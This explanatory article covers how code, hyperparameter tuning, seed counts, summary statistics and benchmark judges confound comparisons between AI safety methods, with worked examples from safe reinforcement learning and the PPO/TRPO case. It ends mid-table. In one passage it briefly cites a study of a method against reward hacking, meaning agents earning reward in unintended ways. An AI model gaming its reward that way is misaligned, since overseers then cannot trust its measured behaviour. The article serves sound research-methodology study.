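# Implementation-level confounds in comparisons between AI safety methods

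## How safety methods are compared and where implementation enters

An AI safety method is a training or modification technique meant to make an AI system safer. Some methods train a robot or a game-playing program to do a task while keeping a measure of harm under a limit. Others train a language model on people's choices between answers, or try to stop later training from undoing the model's refusal of harmful requests. Researchers usually support a new method by training one system with it and another with an older method, testing both and reporting which scored better. To run either method, someone has to write it as a program, choose the program's settings, start it from some random state and condense the results into a number. An implementation-level confound is a difference between the two sides in any of these steps that can change the scores. Readers may then credit the method with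 a lead that came from the program or the settings.

Suppose a research group has a new method for training a delivery robot in simulation. The robot earns points for delivering parcels and incurs a cost for bumping into people, and the average cost per episode must stay under 25. The group writes its own program for the new method, tries 50 combinations of settings and keeps the best. To compare it with an older method, the group runs a program that another laboratory released some years ago, using the default settings. It trains the robot three times with each method. The new method averages 20 points at a cost of 24, and the older one averages 14 points at a cost of 22.

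The six-point lead shows that one package of method, program and settings did better than another on this task and in these few runs. That is useful to someone choosing between the two programs, but it is weak evidence about the methods, because the older method might also have reached 20 in the newer program, or after 50 attempts at finding good settings. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction, noting that an experiment with released codebases at their defaults compares the systems and leaves open how the underlying algorithms compare. An unfair comparison can arise without bad faith, because the people who propose a method have spent months with it and know what suits it, and the older method rarely gets the same care. Patterson and colleagues call this the designer's curse.

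### Training runs, policies and preference pairs

The robot learns by reinforcement learning. An agent, here the program that steers the robot, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability, depending on what the agent observes. Training adjusts the policy so that the rewards over an episode, one attempt at the task from start to finish, add up to more. Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) keeps a second number, the cost, which rises when the agent does something harmful. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem as follows:

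maximize E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here r and c are the reward and the cost at each step, E is the average over episodes, and d is the cost limit, which a person chooses. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the same work, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well, reckless driving can earn more than careful driving. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate in advance, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car stays within that rate.

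A training run is one pass through this process, from an untrained policy to a final one. The program may save copies of the policy along the way, called checkpoints. Two runs of the same program can end quite differently because neural networks start from random weights and each agent then sees different data. In reinforcement learning, that data depends on what the agent has already learned. The seed is the number that fixes the program's random choices.

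A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the policy. Patterson and colleagues call an algorithm fully specified once every hyperparameter has a value. Experiments run only fully specified algorithms, but people usually use the results to make claims about the algorithm in general.

A base language model has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and fine-tuning trains it further for some purpose. In the recipe in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers first fine-tune the model on example answers so that it responds to questions. They then collect preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. They train a reward model on these pairs to score any answer, then use reinforcement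 learning to shift the language model towards answers that score higher. Developers can apply a safety method at any of these stages, for instance by including pairs in which the preferred answer declines a dangerous request.

The older method in a comparison is the baseline, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as a reference point for judging how well another model performs. A benchmark is a shared set of tasks or prompts with a rule for scoring the responses, and the benchmark score is the resulting number.

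### Splitting the observed gap

In statistics, a confound is a factor that affects the outcome and is also associated with the factor being studied. If a clinic gives a new drug mostly to its younger patients, age confounds the drug's apparent effect. The standards organization ASTM defines confounding as combining the effect of one factor indistinguishably with the effects of others. Designers of planned experiments sometimes confound effects on purpose when those effects hardly interest them. When researchers compare safety methods, the confounding is usually accidental and obscures the effect they are trying to measure.

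The gap between two reported scores can be written out as a sum:

observed gap = method effect + code effect + tuning effect + summary effect + seed noise

The method effect is the difference that would remain if both methods ran in one codebase, with equal tuning and the same way of summarizing results, over enough seeds for luck to average out. The code effect comes from differences between the programs, the tuning effect from unequal effort in choosing hyperparameters, and the summary effect from turning whole training curves into single numbers. Seed noise is chance variation between runs. In the robot example, the published averages fit more than one breakdown of the six points. In the order above, the effects could be 5 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0, or they could be −1 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 1, in which case the new method is slightly worse than the old one.

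Running each method with more seeds reduces the seed noise but leaves the effects of code and tuning unchanged. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) therefore model the whole process, including the hyperparameter search, and treat a benchmark result as a single draw from a random variable. They warn that uncontrolled factors can outweigh the difference between the methods.

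The terms in the sum can also depend on each other. Suppose that tuning, summary and luck contribute nothing to the six points, and that the group runs the two combinations it had left out. All the numbers are invented.

| Points per episode | Older codebase | Newer codebase |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 14 | 17 |
| New method | 15 | 20 |

In the older codebase, switching to the new method gains one point, and the remaining five come from the change of code. In the newer codebase, the same switch gains three points, and the change of code accounts for the other three. Both ways of dividing the six-point difference are correct because the new method benefits more from the newer code than the old method does, perhaps because that code rescales rewards and the new method is sensitive to their size. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it means that a method's effect has a definite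 size only for a given codebase and settings. Bouthillier and colleagues similarly note that sources of random variation are not independent, so their separate variances do not add up to the total.

### Codebase, tuning budget, seeds and summary

A codebase is a particular program that implements a method. Papers define algorithms mathematically, which leaves many details for the programmer to decide. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, gives an example from Atari games, a common test for reinforcement learning. In games that give the player several lives, a program can end the training episode when one life is lost or only when the game is over, and this choice can change the scores considerably. By default, the software libraries Dopamine and Gymnasium end the episode only when the game is over, while CleanRL and StableBaselines3 end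 it when a life is lost. A researcher who compares an algorithm from CleanRL with one from Dopamine under these defaults has also changed when episodes end, perhaps without noticing. Implementations can also differ in the training algorithm itself. A change that appears only in the code, or that a paper mentions only as an auxiliary detail, is called a code-level optimization. Reward scaling is a typical example.

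The tuning budget is the number and range of hyperparameter settings that researchers try for a method before they report its result. Patterson and colleagues use a simulated spacecraft landing to show how unequal tuning can mislead. A supposedly new algorithm looks much better than DQN, a well-known older one, when DQN runs with settings suited to another task, but DQN improves greatly once they retune it for the landing task. They add that one good setting is enough to show that a new method works, while anyone who claims that the baseline fails must address whether it would also fail at other settings. A fair comparison may therefore need more work on the baseline than on the new method.

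Seed counts matter because an average over a few runs can mislead. Suppose the robot group's three runs of the new method scored 27, 17 and 16, and its three runs of the baseline scored 15, 14 and 13. The averages are 20 and 14, as reported. Without the run at 27, the lead falls from 6 points to 2.5. Using few seeds makes the comparison noisier but doesn't bias it toward either method. Bias arises when someone drops a failed run, or tries several seeds for one method and keeps the best.

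The result of a comparison also depends on which part of the training curve is used to represent each method. Because scores go up and down during training, researchers often smooth the curve by averaging each point with neighbouring or earlier ones, or they pick one checkpoint. If the baseline peaks at 18 points halfway through training and falls to 14 by the end, while the new method finishes at its peak of 20, the gap is two points between the best checkpoints and six between the final ones. Comparing the new method's best checkpoint with the baseline's last one can show a lead even when the two curves are identical.

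### Faults of the measuring instrument

The score itself is often unsound. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) divides a safety benchmark into a set of prompts and a scorer. The scorer commonly includes a judge model (a language model that grades other models' answers), the judge's instructions, and the threshold at which an answer counts as unsafe. Changing the judge or the threshold can change the score for the same answers.

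Researchers can distinguish such faults from implementation-level confounds by what they must change to expose them. If the ranking changes when they replace the judge but keep the trained models and their answers, the fault is in the measurement. Implementation is the cause if the ranking changes when they retrain the baseline in the same codebase with an equal tuning budget, keeping the benchmark and judge fixed. They can expose summary effects without retraining by applying the same rule to both sets of training curves.

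Many measurement errors affect both methods about equally. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the actual harm. This limits the practical value of a lead but favors neither method. Errors are harder to deal with when they vary with the method. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that was meant to catch falsehoods an agent asserted, but also counted teammates' errors that the agent had only reported. This mistake varied with the treatment being tested, so it biased the comparison instead of adding noise. Something similar could happen, even with equal code and tuning, if a safety method taught a model to apologize and the judge counted every apology as a refusal.

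### Two scores, a limit and the worst case

Safe RL methods are compared on both reward and cost, usually with a limit on the cost, whereas much of machine learning ranks methods by a single score. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it. Of two agents that keep it and have trained equally long, one ranks higher only if it has a lower cost during training or a higher reward and is no worse on the other measure, so some pairs can't be ranked. In *CRAX*, a set of safe RL tasks (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a policy is safe if its cost per episode stays below 25, and the safe method with the highest reward wins.

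A limit like this magnifies small implementation effects. The new method in the robot example scores 20 points at a cost of 24. If a detail of the code added two units of cost, the method would still score 20 points, but it would exceed the limit and fail instead of winning. Tuning makes this worse, because a group that keeps the highest-scoring settings among those that passed will tend to choose some that passed partly by luck.

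Even when cost is well below the limit, a lead in reward can be misleading. Settings that make an agent bolder may raise both reward and cost, so one method can be ahead on reward only because its tuning left it at a riskier point. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), another collection of safe RL tasks, keeps reward and cost separate because a single combined number can hide the trade-off. Language models present the same difficulty, since a model that refuses every request scores perfectly on harmlessness but is useless. Pass-or-fail scoring is common for language models too. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed relied mainly or wholly on the share of responses that passed or failed, which gives a minor lapse the same weight as a serious one.

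*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a limit on expected cost does not guarantee that every episode stays under it. An average cost of 24 could come from nine episodes at 10 and one at 150. Researchers who care about the bad episode can instead limit the probability of a high total cost, or the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes, both of which Ray and colleagues mention. *TCRL* (2026), a method for agents whose observations an attacker may disturb, constrains the worst-case cost that a bounded attack can cause.

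Harm during training may also matter if the robot learns among real people. Ray and colleagues measure it by the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. They acknowledge that a run whose costs swing widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

Averaging over seeds hides bad outcomes in the same way. Three trained policies with costs of 5, 5 and 62 also average 24, but whoever deploys the third gets the policy with a cost of 62. If one training run in twenty goes badly wrong, there is about an 86% chance that three runs will include no such failure.

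## How seeds and tuning trials produce a false ranking

Seed noise can rank the worse of two methods first even when the comparison is otherwise fair. How often this happens depends on the number of runs and on how much a method's scores vary from seed to seed. The usual measure of this variation is the standard deviation, s, which is roughly the typical distance between one run's score and the method's average over many seeds.

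### How many seeds a comparison needs

An average over n independent runs has variance s²/n. If two methods each run n times and scatter equally, the variances of their averages add up, so the gap between the averages has variance 2s²/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the measured gap:

standard error = s√(2/n)

If each method's scores have standard deviation s across seeds, the standard error of the gap between two methods' mean scores is 0.82s with three seeds per method and 0.45s with ten. A new method that is truly worse than the baseline by 0.5s still ranks first whenever chance moves the gap by more than 0.5s in its favor. If scores are normally distributed, this happens about 27% of the time with three seeds and 13% with ten.

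Researchers usually want a test that reports a difference between equal methods at most 5% of the time and detects a real gap 80% of the time. The second figure is the test's power. The two requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and setting their sum equal to a true gap d gives the number of seeds per method:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)² ≈ 15.7 × (s/d)²

If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s, detecting a gap of s between two methods takes about 16 seeds per method, and detecting a gap of 0.5s takes about 63. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) sets out calculations of this kind for reinforcement learning, and *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) applies the same formula to reinforcement learning for language models. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, a gain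 of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99.

These figures treat s as known, but a group with three runs must estimate it from those runs. That estimate is so imprecise that a 95% confidence interval for one method's average must extend 4.30 standard errors either side of it, compared with 2.26 for ten runs, according to Patterson and colleagues. In the robot example, with three runs per method and allowing for the methods' unequal scatter, the 95% interval for the six-point lead is roughly −9 to 21. Three runs can also give similar results by chance, which makes the interval too narrow, as Tomilin and colleagues saw on two safe RL tasks.

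Fine-tuned language models also vary from seed to seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes fine-tuning a model repeatedly with LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Only the seed differed between runs, and the resulting variation was roughly twice the error from the limited number of test questions. A larger test set would reduce that error but not the variation between seeds.

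### Scores that do not follow a bell curve

The calculations above assume that scores are normally distributed and equally scattered, but reinforcement learning scores often violate both assumptions. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran two common algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the score distributions were compatible with a normal distribution. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of PPO runs failed, and the range of one standard deviation around the average did not include those failures.

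*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar split for the algorithm DQN on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. About 70% of runs score around 20 and the other 30% around 250, so the average is near 89, which few runs come close to. With three runs, there is a 34% chance that all three score around 20 and a 3% chance that all three score around 250.

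Rare failures are harder to notice. On another small task, PuddleWorld, about 5% of DQN runs scored very badly, so ten runs had a 60% chance of including none. Patterson and colleagues found that intervals from such a sample were too narrow and too high. They needed about 20 runs for accurate intervals and 30 for an accurate average.

An early demonstration, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), used ten runs of one algorithm, TRPO, with identical settings. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average training curves differed by a statistically significant amount. This was one of 126 possible splits, so the example shows that identical programs can appear different, but not how often they would.

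### One hundred runs per algorithm on Atari

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) measured how much small samples had affected published rankings on Atari 100k. This benchmark consists of 26 video games, and an agent gets only 100,000 steps of practice, or two to three hours of play. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on every game. They then repeatedly drew a few of the 100 runs at random and computed the score that a paper with only those runs would have reported.

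The usual score was the median across games, which varied so much between sets of runs that the published order of two algorithms, DER and OTR, may have been wrong. The median was also biased, by an amount that depended on the algorithm. For SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, which is more than a third of SPR's average lead over another algorithm, DrQ. This benchmark needed closer to 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. Some leads also came largely from reporting the best score reached during training instead of the final score.

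The same problem appeared on other benchmarks. On six simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had reportedly beaten. On Procgen, a collection of 16 games, several algorithms published as improvements had only a 50–70% chance of outscoring the older algorithm on a randomly chosen game.

Because few laboratories can do 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues proposed statistics better suited to small samples. The interquartile mean pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean and needs fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement. They paired it with a stratified bootstrap, which draws runs with replacement, separately for each task, recomputes the interquartile mean and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form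 the interval. On Atari 100k, these intervals were reliable from about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores to pool, far more than a safety comparison on one or two tasks has.

### How later work uses and criticizes these tools

These statistics are now common, including in work on safety methods. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a method meant to stop agents from earning reward in unintended ways. The researchers first compared methods over three seeds, then extended the comparison to nine and reported interquartile means with bootstrap intervals. Some of the method's leads were not statistically significant, but its interquartile mean was at least as high as every baseline's from the second round of feedback onward.

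Bootstrap intervals can't make up for very few seeds. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, reports three intervals that all exclude zero, and states that with three seeds their coverage is only approximate. The error can be large. Suppose two methods share three seeds, and a researcher bootstraps the average of the three differences in score. Each seed has a 1 in 27 chance, or 3.7%, of being drawn all three times in a resample. The interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it runs from the smallest difference to the largest. If the methods are equally good, and each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, all three differences have the same sign in 25% of comparisons, and the "95%" interval wrongly excludes zero. Intervals that also resample the test items, as those in *How Much, Then Where* do, will behave somewhat differently.

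The main objection to using the interquartile mean for safety is that it discards the worst runs. Suppose eight trained policies have costs of 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 150. Their mean cost is about 24, but their interquartile mean is only 6.5 because it excludes the policy with a cost of 150. *R2R2* (2026), which introduces a method for making reinforcement learning more stable, reports a wider lead over baselines in the mean than in the interquartile mean, and attributes the difference to collapsed baseline runs that the interquartile mean excludes. Patterson and colleagues consider the statistic most useful across collections of tasks where some are trivial and others nearly impossible, but argue that on a single task it can hide an algorithm's real failures.

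Some recent work reports failed runs separately. *SafeExplorer* (2026), on a safe RL method that intervenes when an agent is about to fall, counts the falls before an agent masters its task. It reports the interquartile mean of this count for successful runs, along with the number of runs that never succeeded. If failed runs were scored by their total falls, a policy that never falls and never learns anything would look safest. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends worst-case or tail measures for safety-critical tasks. It also warns that confidence intervals mislead when a study makes many comparisons without correcting for their number. With 20 independent comparisons between equal methods, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false difference is 64%.

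Tanaka and Mahmood criticize the common mistake of reading a narrow confidence interval as evidence that the next training run will turn out well. The interval describes uncertainty about the average and shrinks as runs accumulate, but the spread between trained policies does not shrink.

### The best of many trials

Tuning turns seed noise into a bias. Suppose a group tries k settings that are in truth equally good, runs each once and reports the highest score. It has picked the luckiest run. For normal scores, the expected maximum lies c × s above the true average, where

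c = ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The expression averages x over the cases in which one of the k trials has the value x and the other k − 1 have lower values. Averaging several seeds for each setting divides the excess by the square root of the number of seeds.

| Settings tried | One seed each | Three seeds each | Ten seeds each |
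|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16s | 0.67s | 0.37s |
| 10 | 1.54s | 0.89s | 0.49s |
| 20 | 1.87s | 1.08s | 0.59s |
| 50 | 2.25s | 1.30s | 0.71s |

Suppose the robot group had used the same three seeds both to choose the best of its 50 settings and to report that setting's score. The new method would then lead the untuned baseline by 1.30s on average, even if the two methods and all their settings were equally good. Patterson and colleagues call this maximization bias and point out that a researcher can keep raising the reported score by adding more settings, without improving the algorithm.

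The standard remedy is to pick a setting using one set of seeds, then run that setting on fresh seeds and report only the new runs. The average of the new runs is an unbiased estimate for the chosen setting because those runs did not influence the choice.

Rerunning the best setting on fresh seeds does not remove the real benefit of having run more tuning trials. If the true quality of the settings has standard deviation τ and each trial adds seed noise with standard deviation s, the best of k trials appears to be c√(τ² + s²) better than the average setting, where c grows with k. Only a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of that excess is real. When τ equals s, the best of 50 trials appears 3.18s better than average but is 1.59s better on fresh seeds, while the best of five is 0.82s better on fresh seeds. If the two methods are otherwise identical, the one with 50 trials therefore keeps a lead of 0.77s,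 however many fresh seeds are used.

In practice τ is often larger than s. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) studied ten algorithms that learn from recorded behavior, using 114 datasets. In 92% of algorithm-dataset pairs, scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal.

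Another weakness of the two-stage remedy is that a noisy first stage may pick the wrong setting. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues simulated how often this leads to a wrong ranking. They ran four algorithms 250 times at every setting on six small tasks and treated the ranking from all these runs as correct. They then simulated 10,000 papers by sampling from these runs, tuning the algorithms on every task with fewer runs, and counted how many papers had the wrong ranking.

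| Runs per setting | CliffWorld | Acrobot | MountainCar | PuddleWorld | LunarLander | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 47% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 7% |
| 10 | 19% | 31% | 9% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| 30 | 14% | 22% | 7% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ordering four algorithms correctly is harder than picking the better of two, so these rates would overstate the risk of error in a two-way comparison. They still show that the number of runs needed depends on the task. Three runs were nearly enough on Cartpole, while on Acrobot even 30 runs gave a wrong order in more than a fifth of the papers.

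### Scores at every tuning budget

If the winner depends on how much tuning each side received, a single pair of scores leaves out information that readers need. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best score for every budget up to the number of trials actually run. Their method needs no extra training. For a random search that produced a list of validation scores, the expected best of n trials is

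Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over the observed scores v, and P is the share of trials with a score at most v, or below v. The bracket is the probability that the best of n draws equals v.

Dodge and colleagues gave two text classifiers 50 random tuning trials each. Logistic regression, a simple model, had the higher expected score for budgets below ten trials, and a neural network had the higher score above that. They also tested whether a classifier that uses ELMo, a pretrained language model, should freeze ELMo's weights or fine-tune them. An earlier study had found freezing better. Dodge and colleagues found the same for budgets between about six hours and one day of computing, but fine-tuning was better with ten days, and leaving ELMo out was best with under two hours.

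*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that the formula is biased and tends to give values that are too low. For example, if four trials scored 10, 12, 15 and 20, the formula gives 16.3 for a budget of two, because it allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Averaging the better score over all six pairs of different trials gives 17.0. Tang and colleagues derived an unbiased estimator and also found that bootstrap intervals around the original one were poor. Their criticism concerns the estimate, so the case for showing the whole curve still holds.

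### Opposite conclusions from two search ranges

The range of settings searched can change a ranking, as can the number tried. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) repeated a well-known comparison of optimizers, the rules that update a network's weights during training. In the original image-classification experiment, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and heavy ball, a variant with momentum, had beaten Adam, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Cooper and colleagues got the same result when they tuned only the learning rate. When they also tuned ε, a constant that Adam adds to the divisor in its scaling step, all three optimizers performed about equally. Tests of statistical significance don't guard against this problem, because they cover only the settings that were searched.

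The choice of which learning rates to test also reversed the ranking of two optimizers, Nesterov and heavy ball, in training a small language model. Nesterov did better when the grid was 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, but heavy ball did better when it was 10, 20, 30 and 40.

One objection to the Adam example is that the wider search arguably found a different method and called it Adam. The values of ε that helped were very large, around 10¹⁰ to 10¹² in a later experiment. An ε that large mostly cancels Adam's scaling, so Adam behaves much like heavy ball. Even so, "SGD beats Adam" is not a definite claim until someone specifies which values of ε still count as Adam.

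Cooper and colleagues reason about such cases by defining a tuning procedure as a tuple (H\*, C, Λ, A, M, G, X). H\* is the search algorithm, such as random search, and C is the set of permitted ways to configure it, such as the grid spacing in a grid search. Λ is the set of allowed hyperparameter values, A the training algorithm, M the model, G the random number generator and X the dataset. Each run yields a chosen setting and a log of everything tried. A function F then maps the logs to conclusions, such as "method J beats method K". They call the tuning procedures and F together epistemic hyperparameter optimization.

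They then imagine a demon that wants to mislead the researcher. It can choose search ranges and seeds, repeat searches and delete logs, as long as its expected computing time stays within t. The whole process is t-non-deceptive if, for every statement p,

¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p)

Bp means that the researcher concludes p, and ◇ₜ means that the demon can bring this about within time t. The condition therefore rules out any process in which the demon could lead the researcher to conclude either p or not p.

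Under the proposed defence, a researcher runs K × R random trials, splits them into R groups of K and accepts a claim only if every group supports it. Cooper and colleagues prove that this procedure is t-non-deceptive when R ≥ √(t · e^(γK) / K), where γ limits how much the permitted search distributions may differ.

They tested a looser version on the three optimizers, with 200 trials for each. The program repeatedly drew 11 logs and took the majority verdict, and 78.8% of these verdicts were that SGD did not beat Adam. A researcher would accept that result if they required 75% agreement, but would conclude nothing if they required 80%.

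The guarantee covers only consistency and does not establish which method is better. It also assumes that everyone roughly agrees on the search ranges. If one camp fixes ε at its default and another lets it vary up to 10¹², γ is infinite and no number of groups is enough.

### Whether equal budgets are fair

As a minimum, Patterson and colleagues recommend giving both methods the same number of tuning trials. In their example, a method with one hyperparameter is tested with six values of it, and a method with two is tested with every combination of three values of one and two of the other. Both methods get six trials, but the second is tested with fewer values of each hyperparameter.

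The disadvantage grows quickly with the number of sensitive hyperparameters. Suppose a setting works only if every sensitive hyperparameter falls in the right quarter of its range. A random trial then has a 1 in 4 chance of working for a method with one such hyperparameter, and a 1 in 64 chance for a method with three. Ten trials give the first method a 94% chance of finding a working setting and the second a 15% chance. The second would need about 183 trials to reach 94%.

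Defenders of equal budgets can reply that needing 183 tuning trials is a real fault in a method. It is a fault for a user who can run only ten. A laboratory that can run 200 cares more about how well the method performs once tuned, so the two users may be right to choose different methods. Curves like those of Dodge and colleagues can help both users choose, provided that the search ranges are reasonable.

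Omi and colleagues found that the ranking of algorithms can depend on the tuning budget. Across 49 shared datasets, an algorithm called BCQ beat another, IQL, under published settings, but IQL came out ahead after tuning. On continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A group that stops tuning when its scores level off may therefore stop before its ranking is reliable.

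Search ranges can favor one method even when both get the right number of trials. A partial check is to see whether good settings cluster at the edge of a range, since better ones may then lie beyond it. Omi and colleagues compared how often a hyperparameter was within 5% of a boundary in the top 10% of trials and in all trials. The median difference was only 0.1 percentage points, though it was 4.8 for one algorithm, CQL. The check can't detect a problem with a hyperparameter that nobody tuned, as with Adam's ε.

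Another approach is to use one setting per method across all tasks. Patterson and colleagues simulated 10,000 experiments this way, each with three tuning seeds per setting and task followed by 250 evaluation seeds, and all of them produced the correct overall ranking. However, this tests something different from tuning for each task, because it favors methods that still work with settings chosen for other tasks. The DeepQ algorithm looked reliable when tuned for each task, but with a single setting it did worse than random actions on two of the six tasks.

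Careful comparisons take many training runs whichever rule a group adopts. Trying 50 settings for each of two methods on three seeds, then running each method's best setting on 63 fresh seeds, takes 426 training runs per task. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, concluded that the cost of rigorous benchmarking in reinforcement learning is often prohibitive, and argued that researchers should supplement it with other kinds of experiment.

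## PPO and TRPO: how much of the difference was code

PPO and TRPO are general reinforcement learning algorithms. Many safe RL methods build on one of them, and developers also use PPO to train language models. OpenAI researchers introduced PPO in 2017 as a simpler successor to TRPO that earned more reward. Within three years, other researchers had traced most of the extra reward to details of PPO's code. Their tests are old and use small simulated robots, but the same experimental design works for any pair of methods.

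### The two update rules

Both algorithms repeat a cycle. The policy acts for a while, the program records the results, and an update makes the actions that turned out well more likely. A second network, the value network, predicts how much reward will follow from each state. The program uses these predictions to estimate each action's advantage Â, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average action in that state. It also computes the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one:

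r(θ) = π_θ(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

Here π_θ(a|s) is the probability that a policy with network weights θ chooses action a in state s. Raising the average of r(θ)Â shifts probability toward good actions. The old policy collected the data, however, so the estimates are reliable only for policies close to it. TRPO therefore limits the change:

maximize E[r(θ)Â] subject to E[KL(π_old, π_θ)] ≤ δ

The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved that reward can't fall if each update maximizes a similar objective minus a penalty on the largest KL divergence in any state. That penalty would allow only tiny steps, so the practical algorithm instead limits the average KL divergence over states to at most δ.

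To find a step, TRPO approximates the objective by a linear function and the KL divergence by a quadratic one, then solves for the best direction. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes how the program then checks the step against the recorded data and shortens it until the objective has improved and the KL divergence is within the limit. If no step passes, the program keeps the old policy. These calculations mean that TRPO requires a lot of computation.

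PPO drops the constraint and changes the objective instead:

maximize E[min(r(θ)Â, clip(r(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)]

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range, and ε is often 0.2. With that setting, an action with an advantage of 2 contributes 2.4 whether its ratio is 1.2 or 1.5, so making it even more likely gains nothing. For an action with an advantage of −2, the gain stops once the ratio falls to 0.8. If an update wrongly raises that action's ratio to 1.5, the minimum is the unclipped value of −3, so training still pushes the probability back down.

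*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) compared PPO with a tuned version of TRPO and several other algorithms on simulated robots that learn to run, hop or swim. PPO scored highest on almost all the tasks.

### One algorithm in three codebases

TRPO's score depended heavily on which implementation was used. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same hyperparameters, and also ran PPO from OpenAI's Baselines library. The table gives average final scores over five seeds, with standard errors, on HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) and Hopper (a single leg).

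| Algorithm and code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 1939 ± 140 | 2674 ± 227 |
| TRPO, rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1303 ± 89 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2828 ± 70 |
| PPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2201 ± 323 | 2790 ± 62 |

On HalfCheetah, PPO leads the Baselines version of TRPO by 1,996 points but leads the original version by only 262, which is less than one standard error of the gap. On Hopper, PPO is far ahead of the rllab version and level with the original and Baselines versions. A researcher could therefore report a large win for PPO or no clear difference, depending on which TRPO program they used.

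Seeds add to the uncertainty, because the ten TRPO runs that differed only in their seeds, yet gave two different average curves when split into groups of five, were also on HalfCheetah. A t-test between the two groups gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Colas and colleagues point out that every deep reinforcement learning paper in Henderson and colleagues' review used five seeds or fewer. Still, the gap between the original and Baselines versions of TRPO on HalfCheetah is about six standard errors, which is hard to attribute to seeds.

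### Nine changes in the standard PPO code

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identifies nine code-level optimizations in the Baselines implementation of PPO that the PPO paper barely described or left out, and that the TRPO baselines lacked.

| Optimization | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Value function clipping | Limits how far the value network's predictions move in an update |
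| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by a running standard deviation |
| Orthogonal initialization and layer scaling | Starts the networks from orthogonal weight matrices, with a different scale for each layer |
| Learning rate annealing | Lowers the learning rate during training, on some tasks |
| Reward clipping | Cuts rewards off at a fixed range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10 |
| Observation normalization | Rescales observations to mean zero and variance one |
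| Observation clipping | Cuts observations off at a fixed range, usually −10 to 10 |
| Tanh activations | Uses the hyperbolic tangent function between network layers |
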